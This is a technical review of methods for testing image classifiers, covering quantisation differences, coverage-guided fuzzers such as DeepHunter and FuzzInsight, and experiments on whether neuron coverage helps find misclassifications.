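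Many of these changes cancel out, so accuracy doesn't reveal them. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. It changed about 320 answers, and the remaining 104 or so replaced one wrong label with another. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) describes the same three categories. A tester has to decide which of them count as failures. If the copy must reproduce the original, all of the roughly 320 changes are failures. If the aim is correct labels, the 114 new errors matter most, and the tester needs the true labels to identify them.

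Where accuracy held up, most of the changed answers were ones the original network had been undecided about. Rane used this to build a quick test from the 200 images, out of 2,000 training images, with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities. At least one of these 200 changed its label in all 40 conversions that altered 0.5% or more of the answers on the main set. With 200 random images instead, the test caught 95% of those conversions. A tester can run this check on an 8-bit copy before any fuzzing. Fuzzing is more useful in a case like Odena and Goodfellow's, where 10,000 ordinary images revealed no difference.

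The result of either test applies only to the copy tested. An 8-bit converter sets its rounding from a small sample of images, and two copies of ResNet-50 made with the same settings but different samples classified 3.44% of the photographs differently. The tester therefore has to repeat the test after each conversion.

### Errors that the copy repeats

Disagreement with a quantised copy can also point to inputs that the original network often misclassifies. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), ResNet-50 correctly classified 30.1% of the images where the compared outputs differed most, and 70.8% of the rest.

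However, a network's own scores may predict its errors about as well as comparing it with a second copy does. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tried to predict which multiple-choice questions a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, would get wrong. They measured each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Disagreement between an 8-bit version and a lower-precision copy scored 0.684, while the 8-bit version's own uncertainty, which requires no second copy, scored 0.682.

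Their figures also show that a comparison of this kind can miss most errors. The 8-bit version got 50.5% of the questions wrong, but its answers differed from those of the 16-bit original on only 5.0%. Even if the 8-bit version was wrong every time the two differed, both gave the same wrong answer on at least 45.5% of the questions, so comparing them would miss at least nine in ten of the 8-bit version's errors.

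## DeepHunter and FuzzInsight: realistic image changes, seed choice and running cost

TensorFuzz mutates images only by adding white noise, which reproduces few of the conditions in which cameras are used. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used a similar coverage-guided loop with more natural changes, such as blurring, rotation and changes in brightness, and chose seeds by how often the fuzzer had already mutated them. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) later varied the parts of this design to measure what each one contributes and how much overhead it adds.

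### Eight changes and their limits

Xie, Chen and colleagues describe DeepHunter's eight image changes in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*. Four alter pixel values by changing contrast or brightness, or by adding blur or noise. The other four are affine changes, which move or reshape the picture but keep straight lines straight. These are translation (a shift), scaling, shearing (a slant) and rotation. None of the eight needs a gradient, although DeepHunter still reads the network's activations to measure coverage.

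DeepHunter's oracle, like DLFuzz's, checks whether the network gives the same answer before and after an image is changed. But DeepHunter starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so a different answer must be wrong if the picture still shows the same thing. This requires a correct label for every original image.

If a mutated image changes the network's answer, DeepHunter saves it as a failed test. If the answer stays the same and the image raises coverage, DeepHunter adds it to the queue and can mutate it again. A misclassified image therefore never becomes a seed, whereas it could in DLFuzz's pseudocode. A developer who updates the network can also rerun the images that passed to check whether the update has broken anything.

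Small changes can add up to a large one. Nine rotations of 20 degrees turn a 6 into a 9. DeepHunter therefore allows at most one affine change between an original image and any of its descendants. Pixel changes may follow one another, within a limit that *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the preprint of the DeepHunter paper, sets out. The limit combines L-infinity distance with L0 distance, the number of pixels that differ:

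- If fewer than a share α of the pixels differ, each of them may change by any amount.
- Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a share β of the full brightness range.

With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, for example, the fuzzer may change up to 15 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by any amount, or all of them by up to a fifth of the range of pixel values. A fifth of the range is about 20 times the average change per pixel in DLFuzz's MNIST images.

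Even a small shift produces a large pixel-by-pixel distance, so DeepHunter applies the same affine change to the original image and measures later pixel changes against that shifted or rotated copy.

Xie and colleagues report that up to 98% of the mutated images were valid. An earlier version of their abstract gave 98% without "up to", so the figure is probably the best case rather than the average.

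### Choosing seeds by how often they have been used

Let g(s) be the number of times the fuzzer has mutated seed s. DeepHunter gives the seed a selection probability of

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ while g(s) < (1 − p_min) · γ, and P(s) = p_min after that.

The tester sets γ, which controls how fast the probability falls, and p_min, its lowest value. With γ = 10 and p_min = 0.2, a new seed has a probability of 1, which falls to 0.5 after five mutations and stays at 0.2 from the eighth onwards. These values are relative weights, since they do not add up to one across the queue. The fuzzer is therefore five times as likely to choose a new seed as one mutated eight or more times.

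Xie and colleagues tested this rule by running DeepHunter on the digit classifier LeNet-4 for 2,000 iterations, starting from 500 images and using neuron coverage for guidance. They compared the rule with uniform random choice and with two rules that favour recent seeds, one from TensorFuzz and one from DeepTest, an earlier tool for testing driving networks.

| How the fuzzer chose seeds | Errors found |
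|---|---|
| By how often it had used them | 2,096 |
| Uniformly at random | 2,030 |
| Recent seeds first (TensorFuzz) | 680 |
| Recent seeds first (DeepTest) | 677 |
| Random testing without coverage guidance | 390 |

Choosing seeds by how often they had been used raised the number of errors by 3% over a uniform choice, which could easily be chance. On this network, the fuzzer found two-thirds fewer errors with the rules that favour recent seeds than with these two. Fuzzers for ordinary software have good reason to prefer recent seeds, since a file that has just reached a new branch is close to reaching the branches behind it. The table counts every misclassified image, however, so many of the 2,096 may be near-copies.

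Demir and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with TensorFuzz, using their own version of DeepHunter because the original was not yet public. By TensorFuzz's own measure, the number of new activation vectors, DeepHunter added between 16 and 29 on each of four networks, while TensorFuzz added almost none. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of seed choice, because the tools also change images differently and DeepHunter mutated whole batches of images while TensorFuzz mutated one at a time.

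### Coverage criteria that track each neuron

Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron has exceeded a threshold. Finer criteria use the training data to find the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, low and high, and then record where in relation to that range the tests fall. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, define the main ones:

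- k-multisection neuron coverage divides the range from low to high into k equal sections. It is the share of all sections, over all neurons, that at least one test reaches.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts the two regions outside the range, below low and above high.
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the region above high.
- Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

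In the two-neuron network used earlier, four of the images gave h₁ activations of 0.60, 0.51, 0.35 and 0.10. If h₁ ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k = 4, the first two images fall in the section from 0.50 to 0.75, the third in the section below it and the fourth in the lowest, so the tests cover three of the four sections. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first image would increase neuron coverage.

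None of the four images adds boundary coverage, which would require an activation above 1. The region below 0 is unreachable because ReLU never returns a negative number. The boundary coverage of a ReLU neuron that was ever inactive during training therefore cannot exceed one half.

The percentages depend heavily on these settings. Usman and colleagues found that LeNet-1's neuron coverage on the ordinary MNIST test images fell from 100% to 23.8% when the threshold was raised from 0 to 0.75. Its k-multisection coverage fell from 95.0% to 60.2% when the number of sections was raised from ten to a thousand. Boundary coverage was only 0.87%, because the test images closely resemble the training images and rarely push a neuron outside its usual range.

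A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, comes from NASA's testing of high-integrity software. It requires pairs of tests in which one neuron changes, the other neurons in its layer stay the same, and a neuron in the next layer changes as a result. The full MNIST test set satisfied only 8% to 15% of these conditions on LeNet-5, depending on what counts as a change.

A finer coverage criterion does not necessarily lead the fuzzer to more errors. In the LeNet-4 experiment, DeepHunter found 2,096 errors when guided by neuron coverage, 2,032 with top-k coverage, 1,858 with strong activation coverage, 1,743 with boundary coverage and 1,124 with k-multisection coverage. DeepHunter may have found the fewest errors with k-multisection coverage because the sections are so many and narrow that almost every mutation reaches a new one. The fuzzer would then keep nearly everything,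 as TensorFuzz does when its distance threshold is too small.

### Criteria based on distance from the training data

FuzzInsight compares neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage with four criteria that use only the output of the network's final fully connected layer, rather than tracking individual neurons. This layer outputs one number per class, so an image becomes a vector v of 10 numbers on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Each of the four criteria measures how far v is from the vectors of the training images.

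Three of them are forms of surprise coverage. Likelihood-based surprise estimates how rare vectors like v were in training. It places a bell-shaped bump on every training vector and averages the heights of the bumps at v to get a density f(v). The surprise is −log f(v), which is large where training vectors are sparse.

Distance-based surprise first finds v_a, the nearest training vector with the same predicted class as the image, and then v_b, the nearest vector to v_a from any other class. The surprise is the ratio

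‖v − v_a‖ / ‖v_a − v_b‖.

If v lies 2 units from v_a, and v_a lies 4 units from the nearest other class, the surprise is 0.5. A value above 1 means the image is farther from its nearest familiar example than that example is from the nearest other class.

Mahalanobis surprise measures the distance from the mean μ of the predicted class and takes the spread of the class into account. With Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how much the training vectors vary in each direction, it is

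(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ).

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and no correlation between them. The vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from the mean, but the first has a surprise of 16/4 = 4 and the second has a surprise of 16/1 = 16, because the training images varied less in the second direction.

To turn surprise into a coverage percentage, the tester picks an upper limit, divides the range up to it into equal buckets and calculates the share of buckets that the tests reach.

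The fourth criterion, latent space class dispersion, drops the correction for spread. For each class, it takes the average straight-line distance from the test vectors to the centre of that class in the training data, then averages the results over all classes. It is a distance, not a percentage, so it can exceed 100. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) introduced it to judge test sets. If a test set has about the same dispersion as the training data, the tests stay in familiar regions and give little information about unusual inputs.

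FuzzInsight uses these four criteria differently from the ones that track neurons. It counts a mutated image as progress if the image is more surprising than its parent or farther from the centre of its true class. It does not check whether another test has already reached the same place. This pushes each image away from the training data but does not spread the tests out, so "coverage" is a loose name for what these criteria measure.

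### The 84 configurations

Vekariya and colleagues combined the seven criteria with three ways of choosing seeds and ran every combination on four datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. Each campaign ran for at most 15,000 iterations. The campaigns started from every test image that the network classified correctly, whereas most earlier experiments drew a few hundred seeds at random.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Seeds |
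|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-5 | 98.98% | 9,860 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | spatial transformer network | 92.83% | 24,166 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | spatial transformer network | 99.69% | 12,593 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | VGG-16 | 74.00% | 7,400 |

The changes included brightness, contrast, fog, rain, motion blur and zoom blur. Vekariya and colleagues set no strict distance limit because it would rule out fog, which alters almost every pixel. The resulting images are more relevant to driving than DLFuzz's, whose changes are invisible. But a distance limit is the usual safeguard against changing an image's true class, which the invariance check assumes stays the same. The concern is greatest on SVHN, where Riccio and Tonella found that even DLFuzz's small changes often altered the digit that people saw.

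### The share of seeds that yield failures

A fuzzer can spend most of its time on a few original images and ignore the rest. Vekariya and colleagues measured this with seed queue utilisation, the share of originals from which the fuzzer produced at least one misclassified image.

DeepHunter's rule does not fully prevent such concentration, because it counts uses per image rather than per family (an original and its descendants). If one original has 50 descendants in the queue and another has none, the first family has 51 entries and the second has one. Every new descendant also starts with a selection probability of 1.

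Vekariya and colleagues propose Equalized Sampling, a rule that counts how many times the fuzzer has mutated each original and its descendants. Once that count exceeds 100, the fuzzer skips that family and takes the next seed in the queue.

On average over the four datasets, Equalized Sampling produced failures from 77.58% of the seeds, DeepHunter's rule from 64.61% and TensorFuzz's from 6.99%. The version of TensorFuzz's rule in this experiment picks at random from six candidates, which are the five newest images in the queue and one from anywhere in it. Only about 2,500 of the 15,000 picks come from the whole queue, which explains why most of the seeds produced no failures.

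The limit of 100 is unlikely to explain the advantage over DeepHunter by itself. About 150 originals, only 1.5% of the MNIST seeds, could use up all 15,000 iterations without exceeding it. Varying the limit between 50 and 250 changed utilisation by no more than about one point. The gain probably comes mostly from the published procedure working through the queue in order, which gives most originals a turn.

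On SVHN, the two rules gave almost the same result, at 48.82% and 48.10%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many SVHN seeds fail to produce new coverage whichever rule the fuzzer follows. The budget also limits the result, because 15,000 iterations with one seed each can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 seeds. On CIFAR-100, with two iterations per seed, Equalized Sampling reached up to 99.40%.

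### Two hours or two days

Running time depended heavily on the coverage criterion. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, a campaign took an average of about 128 minutes with latent space class dispersion, 148 with likelihood-based surprise and 152 with Mahalanobis surprise. With k-multisection coverage, the average was 2 days, 4 hours and 29 minutes, nearly 25 times as long as with dispersion.

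These averages hide how strongly the gap depends on the network:

| Criterion | LeNet-5 on MNIST | VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 112 minutes | 126 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | 184 minutes | 2,406 minutes |

On LeNet-5, neuron coverage took only 64% longer than dispersion, but on VGG-16 it took 19 times as long. k-multisection coverage took 9,354 minutes on VGG-16, about six and a half days, while dispersion took 126 minutes. That 126 minutes includes classifying the mutated images, which the network must do under any criterion. If the campaigns processed similar numbers of images, recording coverage took up almost 99% of the k-multisection campaign's time.

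The reason is the number of sections to check. Vekariya and colleagues used 1,500 per neuron, which makes more than 22 million for a network with 14,888 neurons, the number Guo and colleagues give for the ImageNet version of VGG-16. By contrast, dispersion compares one short vector with one class centre. Distance-based surprise is slower than the other three distance criteria because it has to search the training vectors for the nearest neighbours.

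Part of the gap may come from the software rather than the criteria. Neuron coverage needs only one comparison per neuron, which should not slow a campaign 19-fold. Usman and colleagues built their measuring tool on DeepHunter's code and made it 2.5 times faster just by computing several criteria at the same time.

### Similar coverage whatever the guide

The slower criteria would be worth the extra running time if they led the fuzzer to more varied behaviour. To check this, Vekariya and colleagues measured the misclassified images from each campaign by all the criteria, not just the one that had guided the fuzzer. The table gives the images' neuron coverage in per cent, with the rows in the published order.

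| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | SVHN | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test images) | 57.48 | 52.17 | 44.89 |
| Neuron coverage | 76.48 | 81.78 | 63.10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 78.17 | 83.43 | 63.68 |
| Boundary coverage | 79.51 | 84.19 | 65.25 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 80.22 | 84.81 | 65.60 |
| Distance-based surprise | 80.72 | 85.02 | 65.90 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 76.34 | 82.33 | 62.36 |
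| Latent space class dispersion | 81.14 | 85.57 | 66.21 |

All the campaigns raised neuron coverage well above that of the original test images, and their coverage differed by less than five points. Guidance by neuron coverage itself gave one of the lowest values in every column.

However, apart from the Mahalanobis row, every column in the table rises steadily from the first campaign to the last. On these three datasets, the values for k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage rise in the same order. Seven separate campaigns would be very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance. It would appear if the measurement had not been reset, so that each row also included the images from the rows above. In that case, dispersion ranks highest only because it is listed last. The Mahalanobis row, which is close to the neuron coverage row, would fit a separate measurement. The finding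 that the criteria lead to similar neuron coverage would still hold despite this error, but the small lead of dispersion would not.

The similarity is weaker for surprise coverage. On MNIST, likelihood-based surprise coverage ranged from 20.1% to 41.0% depending on the guide. On SVHN, the misclassified images covered at most 60.9% of the buckets for distance-based surprise, while the ordinary test images covered 85.9%. A set of only misclassified images can miss the less surprising buckets, so its lower coverage does not mean that the fuzzer explored less.

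Vekariya and colleagues conclude that testers should choose one of the three criteria that take little time to compute, and need not monitor several at once. *MCM-DeepFuzz* (2026), another recent tool, instead combines six coverage criteria in one fuzzer. If the criteria mostly rise together, combining them adds running time but little new guidance. But the comparison gave every criterion the same number of iterations. Given the same amount of time, a dispersion campaign on VGG-16 could run about 74 times as many iterations as a k-multisection campaign and work through far more seeds.

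### Retraining on the failures

Vekariya and colleagues then retrained each network on the misclassified images from a campaign guided by one criterion, using the correct labels, and tested it on misclassified images from campaigns guided by other criteria.

| Dataset | Misclassified images | Accuracy on held-out images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 163,327 | 2.66% → 89.44% |
| SVHN | 261,509 | 7.12% → 68.63% |
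| GTSRB | 190,984 | 1.13% → 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 923,289 | 0.39% → 85.44% |

The mean gain was 77.53 percentage points, and the mean loss on the original test set was 0.37 points. The choice of criterion again made little difference.

The gain looks larger than it is because the fuzzer saved these images for being misclassified by the original network, which puts the starting accuracy close to zero. A second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights would probably classify some of them correctly without being trained on fuzzed images. Vekariya and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unknown how much of the 77.53-point gain comes from the fuzzed images.

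The held-out images are also only partly new to the network, because all the campaigns started from the same originals and, on CIFAR-100, nearly every original yielded failures. A network that learns the correct label for a foggy picture of a particular bicycle from one campaign can then recognise a blurred picture of the same bicycle from another. A fairer test would keep all the variants of each original in the same set.

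The same overlap affects the 0.37-point loss. Every fuzzed image is an altered copy of a test image with its correct label, so retraining uses the same labels that the network is then tested on. Vekariya and colleagues nevertheless treat the original test set as independent because they did not retrain on the original images.

The results for the different seed rules fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, TensorFuzz's rule produced failures from about a tenth of the test images, and retraining on those failures lowered accuracy on the original test set by 42.77 points. Equalized Sampling produced failures from almost all the seeds, and retraining raised accuracy by 3.42 points. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the seeds, which surely contributed. But the network retrained with Equalized Sampling had also been trained on altered copies of nearly every test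 image it had previously classified correctly.

Overlap cannot explain the 3.42-point rise itself. The network already classified every seed image correctly, so a net gain must come from the 2,600 images it had misclassified, none of which was a seed. Retraining on CIFAR-100 therefore helped the network classify photographs whose copies it had not seen.

The average loss also understates the loss on traffic signs, because a rise on CIFAR-100 offsets most of it. Accuracy on traffic signs fell by 2.01 to 3.1 points, depending on the criterion, although the paper's introduction gives 2.35 points as the largest loss anywhere. The original network misclassified only 38 of the 12,631 test images, so the number of errors rose to roughly 290 to 430, eight to eleven times as many. Developers of a driving system would have to weigh better recognition in fog and blur against several hundred new mistakes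 on ordinary pictures of signs.

### Changes the fuzzer never made

The held-out images came from campaigns that used other coverage criteria but the same kinds of change, so a network trained on fog, rain and blur was tested on fog, rain and blur again. Changing the criterion was also only a mild test of generalisation, because the fuzzer behaved similarly under the different criteria.

The experiment thus does not measure how the network handles changes outside the fuzzer's list, such as a sticker on a traffic sign or the tiny gradient-based changes that DLFuzz makes. Retraining might help with some of these, for instance if the network learns to rely more on a sign's shape and less on its exact colours. The network might equally learn only to handle the particular fog that the software draws. To find out which, a tester could leave fog out of both the fuzzing and the retraining, then test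 the network on foggy versions of photographs that were never used as seeds.

Another gap is that the fuzzer chose all its images to make the original network fail. Retraining moves the boundaries between classes, so the retrained network may fail on images the original classified correctly, even under the same fog and blur. Finding them would require a new fuzzing campaign against the retrained network, which takes about two hours with a criterion that is quick to compute.

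## Experiments on whether neuron coverage helps to find failures

FuzzInsight's campaigns exercised similar numbers of neurons whichever coverage criterion guided them, which raises the question of whether coverage helps a fuzzer. Pei and colleagues argue that it does, because an inactive neuron marks an untested rule, much as code that never runs may hide a fault, and because a search for inactive neurons is less likely to keep finding the same weakness. Ordinary test data leaves many neurons inactive; for example, the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three classifiers of handwritten digits.

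Experiments since 2019 have tested this reasoning, but they often mix three separate questions:

- If two test sets are the same size, does the one with higher coverage contain more failures?
- In the same running time, does a search guided by coverage find more failures than a plain gradient attack or random mutation?
- Are the failures it finds more varied?

A criterion could do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a fuzzer might find fewer failures but more kinds of failure.

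### How many images it takes to reach full coverage

Early doubts about neuron coverage arose because full coverage seemed too easy to reach. Just 25 random MNIST images nearly achieve it, which was one of Odena and Goodfellow's reasons for rejecting the measure. If so few images are enough, neuron coverage can guide the search only at the very start. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also cites the 25-image finding, and adds that a network can still behave wrongly on unusual inputs after coverage has reached 100%.

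This seems to contradict Pei and colleagues, whose 10,000 images fell well short of full coverage. The activation threshold probably explains the difference. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the coverage of whole test sets on ten networks. On a 54-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), coverage was 99.95% at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.4% at 0.9. On the three LeNet networks, coverage at 0.3 was 54.8%, 73.9% and 82.6%, close to the figures from Pei and colleagues. Usman and colleagues found full coverage on LeNet-1 at a threshold of zero, where 25 images may well be nearly enough.

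The 25-image result therefore shows that neuron coverage at a low threshold cannot distinguish a good test set from a poor one. It does not show whether coverage is informative at higher thresholds.

### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test. The researchers trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, which gave 100 networks. They measured each network's coverage on the ordinary test images and assessed its robustness with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. A more robust network has a higher CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer, and a lower Lipschitz constant, which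 limits how far the outputs can move for a given change to the input.

Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. These are Kendall rank correlations, which compare every pair of networks. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in roughly 65% of pairs. The only positive correlation was weak, between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

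A tester has one network and needs to know which images test it best. This part of the experiment does not address that problem, because all the networks for one dataset received the same test images. The correlation shows whether networks in which those images activate more neurons are more robust. Coverage also depends on architecture, as the LeNet figures from Li and colleagues show, so differences in architecture could hide or create a correlation between coverage and robustness across networks.

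The retraining results are closer to practice. For each network and attack, Dong and colleagues compared how much the adversarial images raised coverage with how much retraining on them raised robustness. They found no positive correlation for any coverage criterion. They tentatively suggest that when an ordinary program fails a test, a programmer fixes the bug, whereas retraining can produce a rather different network that is not necessarily more robust.

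### Test sets of equal size

Some of the early evidence for coverage was flawed because adding any images to a test set can raise its coverage. Researchers had added adversarial images, seen coverage rise and concluded that coverage reflects a test set's ability to expose errors. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the flaw on a ResNet-20. A set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

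They therefore held the size of the test set constant. Their main experiment used nine dataset-network pairs, including two driving networks and a speech recogniser. For each pair and each kind of attack, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. If coverage predicts failures, the sets with more adversarial inputs should have higher coverage.

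The table gives the rank correlations for one of the attacks, C&W, which looks for the smallest change that will fool the network.

| Criterion | LeNet-5 on MNIST | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0.27 | −0.49 | 0.24 |
| Strong activation coverage | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.91 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

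Across all 29 combinations of network and attack, the correlation for neuron coverage never exceeded 0.34. It was −0.86 on one driving network with adversarial images made by changing the lighting, so sets with more of these images tended to cover fewer neurons.

Surprise coverage did better, and its likelihood-based version had at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine pairs. But this result depends heavily on the upper limit for surprise, which the tester sets to exclude meaningless inputs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation in the table fell from 0.91 to −0.21 on LeNet-5 and from 0.68 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. They know of no rule for choosing the limit.

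Networks also misclassify ordinary images, without any deliberate attack. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes a 2019 study of such errors by Zenan Li and three co-authors, which also found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the rate of misclassification. According to the same survey, a 2021 study by Ma and others found that measures of a network's uncertainty correlate moderately to strongly with its errors. A tester who can label only a few images would therefore do better to start with those that have high uncertainty than with those that raise neuron coverage.

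### Coverage guidance against gradient attacks

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether trying to increase neuron coverage helps to find failures, which it could do even if coverage does not predict them. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes an image along the gradient while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They compared the plain attack with a version that also rewards higher neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the added reward made PGD worse at producing adversarial images. The 2020 results also suggest that pursuing coverage can make the images look less natural and spread the network's answers less evenly over the classes.

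The two searches differ only in the coverage term, so this is direct evidence about coverage guidance. The two-neuron network from the DLFuzz section shows how the loss can arise. Increasing h₁, which supports the original class, moved the image away from a wrong answer.

Also in 2020, Shenao Yan and others compared DeepHunter with PGD. Yang and colleagues repeated and extended that experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. They added FGSM, which needs less computation because it takes a single gradient step. The networks misclassified a significantly larger share of the images from PGD and FGSM than of the images from DeepHunter (p < 0.001).

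That result is stronger evidence that gradients help than that coverage doesn't. DeepHunter picks its mutations at random, so we should expect PGD to find more failures even if coverage guided a gradient-free search very well. The comparison also measures the share of images misclassified rather than failures found per hour, and the two methods change images in different ways and by different amounts.

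A better test of coverage would compare DeepHunter with a version that makes the same random mutations without using coverage. Xie and colleagues came close to this on LeNet-4, where DeepHunter found far more errors than random testing. However, if random testing always started from the original images, as it probably did in TensorFuzz's comparison with random search, that alone could explain much of the gap.

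### Whether coverage makes failures more useful

Yang and colleagues also tested whether failures that raise coverage are better for retraining. They used DeepHunter to collect two kinds of misclassified image, those that activated new neurons and those that did not, and retrained networks on each kind. The retrained networks did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures, such as misclassification rate and confidence in wrong answers (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). Because both kinds of image were failures, the comparison isolates the effect of raising coverage, but it cannot rule out a small benefit.

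Yang and colleagues' other results give a reason to use both DeepHunter and gradient attacks. After retraining on images from gradient attacks, the networks became less accurate on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Retraining on gradient attacks also failed to protect the networks when DeepHunter could change only contrast, brightness, noise and single pixels. DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur images, which the gradient attacks lack, may therefore not be the only reason that retraining failed.

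They conclude that the two methods uncover different defects, but coverage may not be the reason. A uniform change in brightness is very different from the pixel-by-pixel pattern of a gradient attack, even though both only alter pixel values, so DeepHunter might find the same defects with its coverage feedback switched off.

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) compared fuzzing runs with and without a requirement that mutated photographs raise neuron coverage. They tested YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around people, on photographs of crowds. A mutated photograph counted as a bug if it reduced mean average precision, which penalises both missed people and false boxes, to 60% of the original's score or less (30% in a stricter version). They then retrained the network on the bugs from each run.

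The table shows the average improvement over the original network's score, as a percentage of that score.

| Bugs used for retraining | Coverage had to rise? | Gain on clean photographs | Gain on adversarial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | yes | 26.29% | 60.25% |
| Natural changes | no | 25.93% | 63.46% |
| Adversarial changes | yes | 26.35% | 63.50% |
| Adversarial changes | no | 27.16% | 67.19% |

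The coverage requirement did not help, but the evidence that it does harm is weak. Each "no" row is based on only two networks. The two retrained on natural changes gained 58.34% and 68.58% on adversarial photographs, a gap about three times the average difference between retraining with and without the requirement. The requirement also rejects some bugs, which leaves fewer images for retraining.

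Extra data may account for a good deal of the gains. The bugs came from 5,000 photographs that the original network had not trained on, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues also added the unmodified versions to the retraining set. This affects all four rows, so it does not favour either side of the comparison.

Their figures for the original network are also relevant to whether coverage predicts failures. Corruptions such as noise and blur reduced the network's score from 43.45% to 25.32%, but the corrupted photographs covered slightly fewer neurons than the clean ones (63.66% against 64.81% at a threshold of 0.25).

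### Coverage as a measure of variety

These results are consistent with the view that coverage measures how varied a test set is. Pei and colleagues found that images of different digits share fewer active neurons than images of the same digit, which supports this view. A 2024 study by Yan and others, which the survey by Guo and colleagues summarises, also supports it. The study compared test sets of equal size that contained different numbers of classes. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of classes, especially when there were few classes.

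Surprise coverage correlated with errors in that study but responded little to the number of classes. The criteria that track variety therefore seem to differ from those that track errors. This is plausible because a photograph of a new kind of object activates feature detectors that earlier images did not. An adversarial photograph of a bus still contains wheels and windows, so it may activate mostly the same neurons as the original.

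Varied inputs do not guarantee varied failures, however. One way to measure variety in the network's answers is output impartiality, which Harel-Canada and colleagues used. With p_c for the share of tests that the network assigns to class c, and C for the number of classes, it is

−Σ_c p_c log p_c / log C.

With ten classes, the value is 1 if the predictions are spread evenly, 0.30 if they are split equally between two classes and 0 if they all fall in one. But a set of correctly classified images with equal numbers from each class also scores 1. To measure the variety of failures, a tester has to apply the formula only to the wrong predictions, as Yuan and co-authors did in 2023, or count the distinct wrong labels, as Lee and colleagues did.

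On VGG-19, Lee and colleagues' tool Adapt achieved the highest neuron coverage and found the most distinct wrong labels, which gives some support for coverage. But Adapt also chose neurons differently from the other methods, so coverage itself may not explain the result. DeepXplore's test with the coverage term on and off is also inconclusive.

Testers can also get variety with less computation. They can choose seeds evenly across the predicted classes without measuring any activations, or use FuzzInsight's Equalized Sampling, which spreads the work over the seeds by counting mutations. Coverage would have to produce more varied failures than these simple rules do to justify the extra computation.

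### Measuring the spread of a whole layer

Another reply is that the early criteria were too crude. Yuan and co-authors proposed a replacement in 2023, Neural Coverage (NLC), which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) review in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Yuan and co-authors set out eight requirements for a criterion, including that it should use exact activations instead of thresholds, take account of neurons that vary together, describe how activations are distributed across a layer, and need no settings from the tester.

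For a layer with m neurons, NLC is

(1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the covariance of the activations of neurons i and j over the test set. When i = j, this is the variance of a single neuron. The total for the network is the sum over its layers. If a layer has two neurons with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1, its NLC is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. A thousand near-copies of one image score close to zero, however strongly they activate the neurons.

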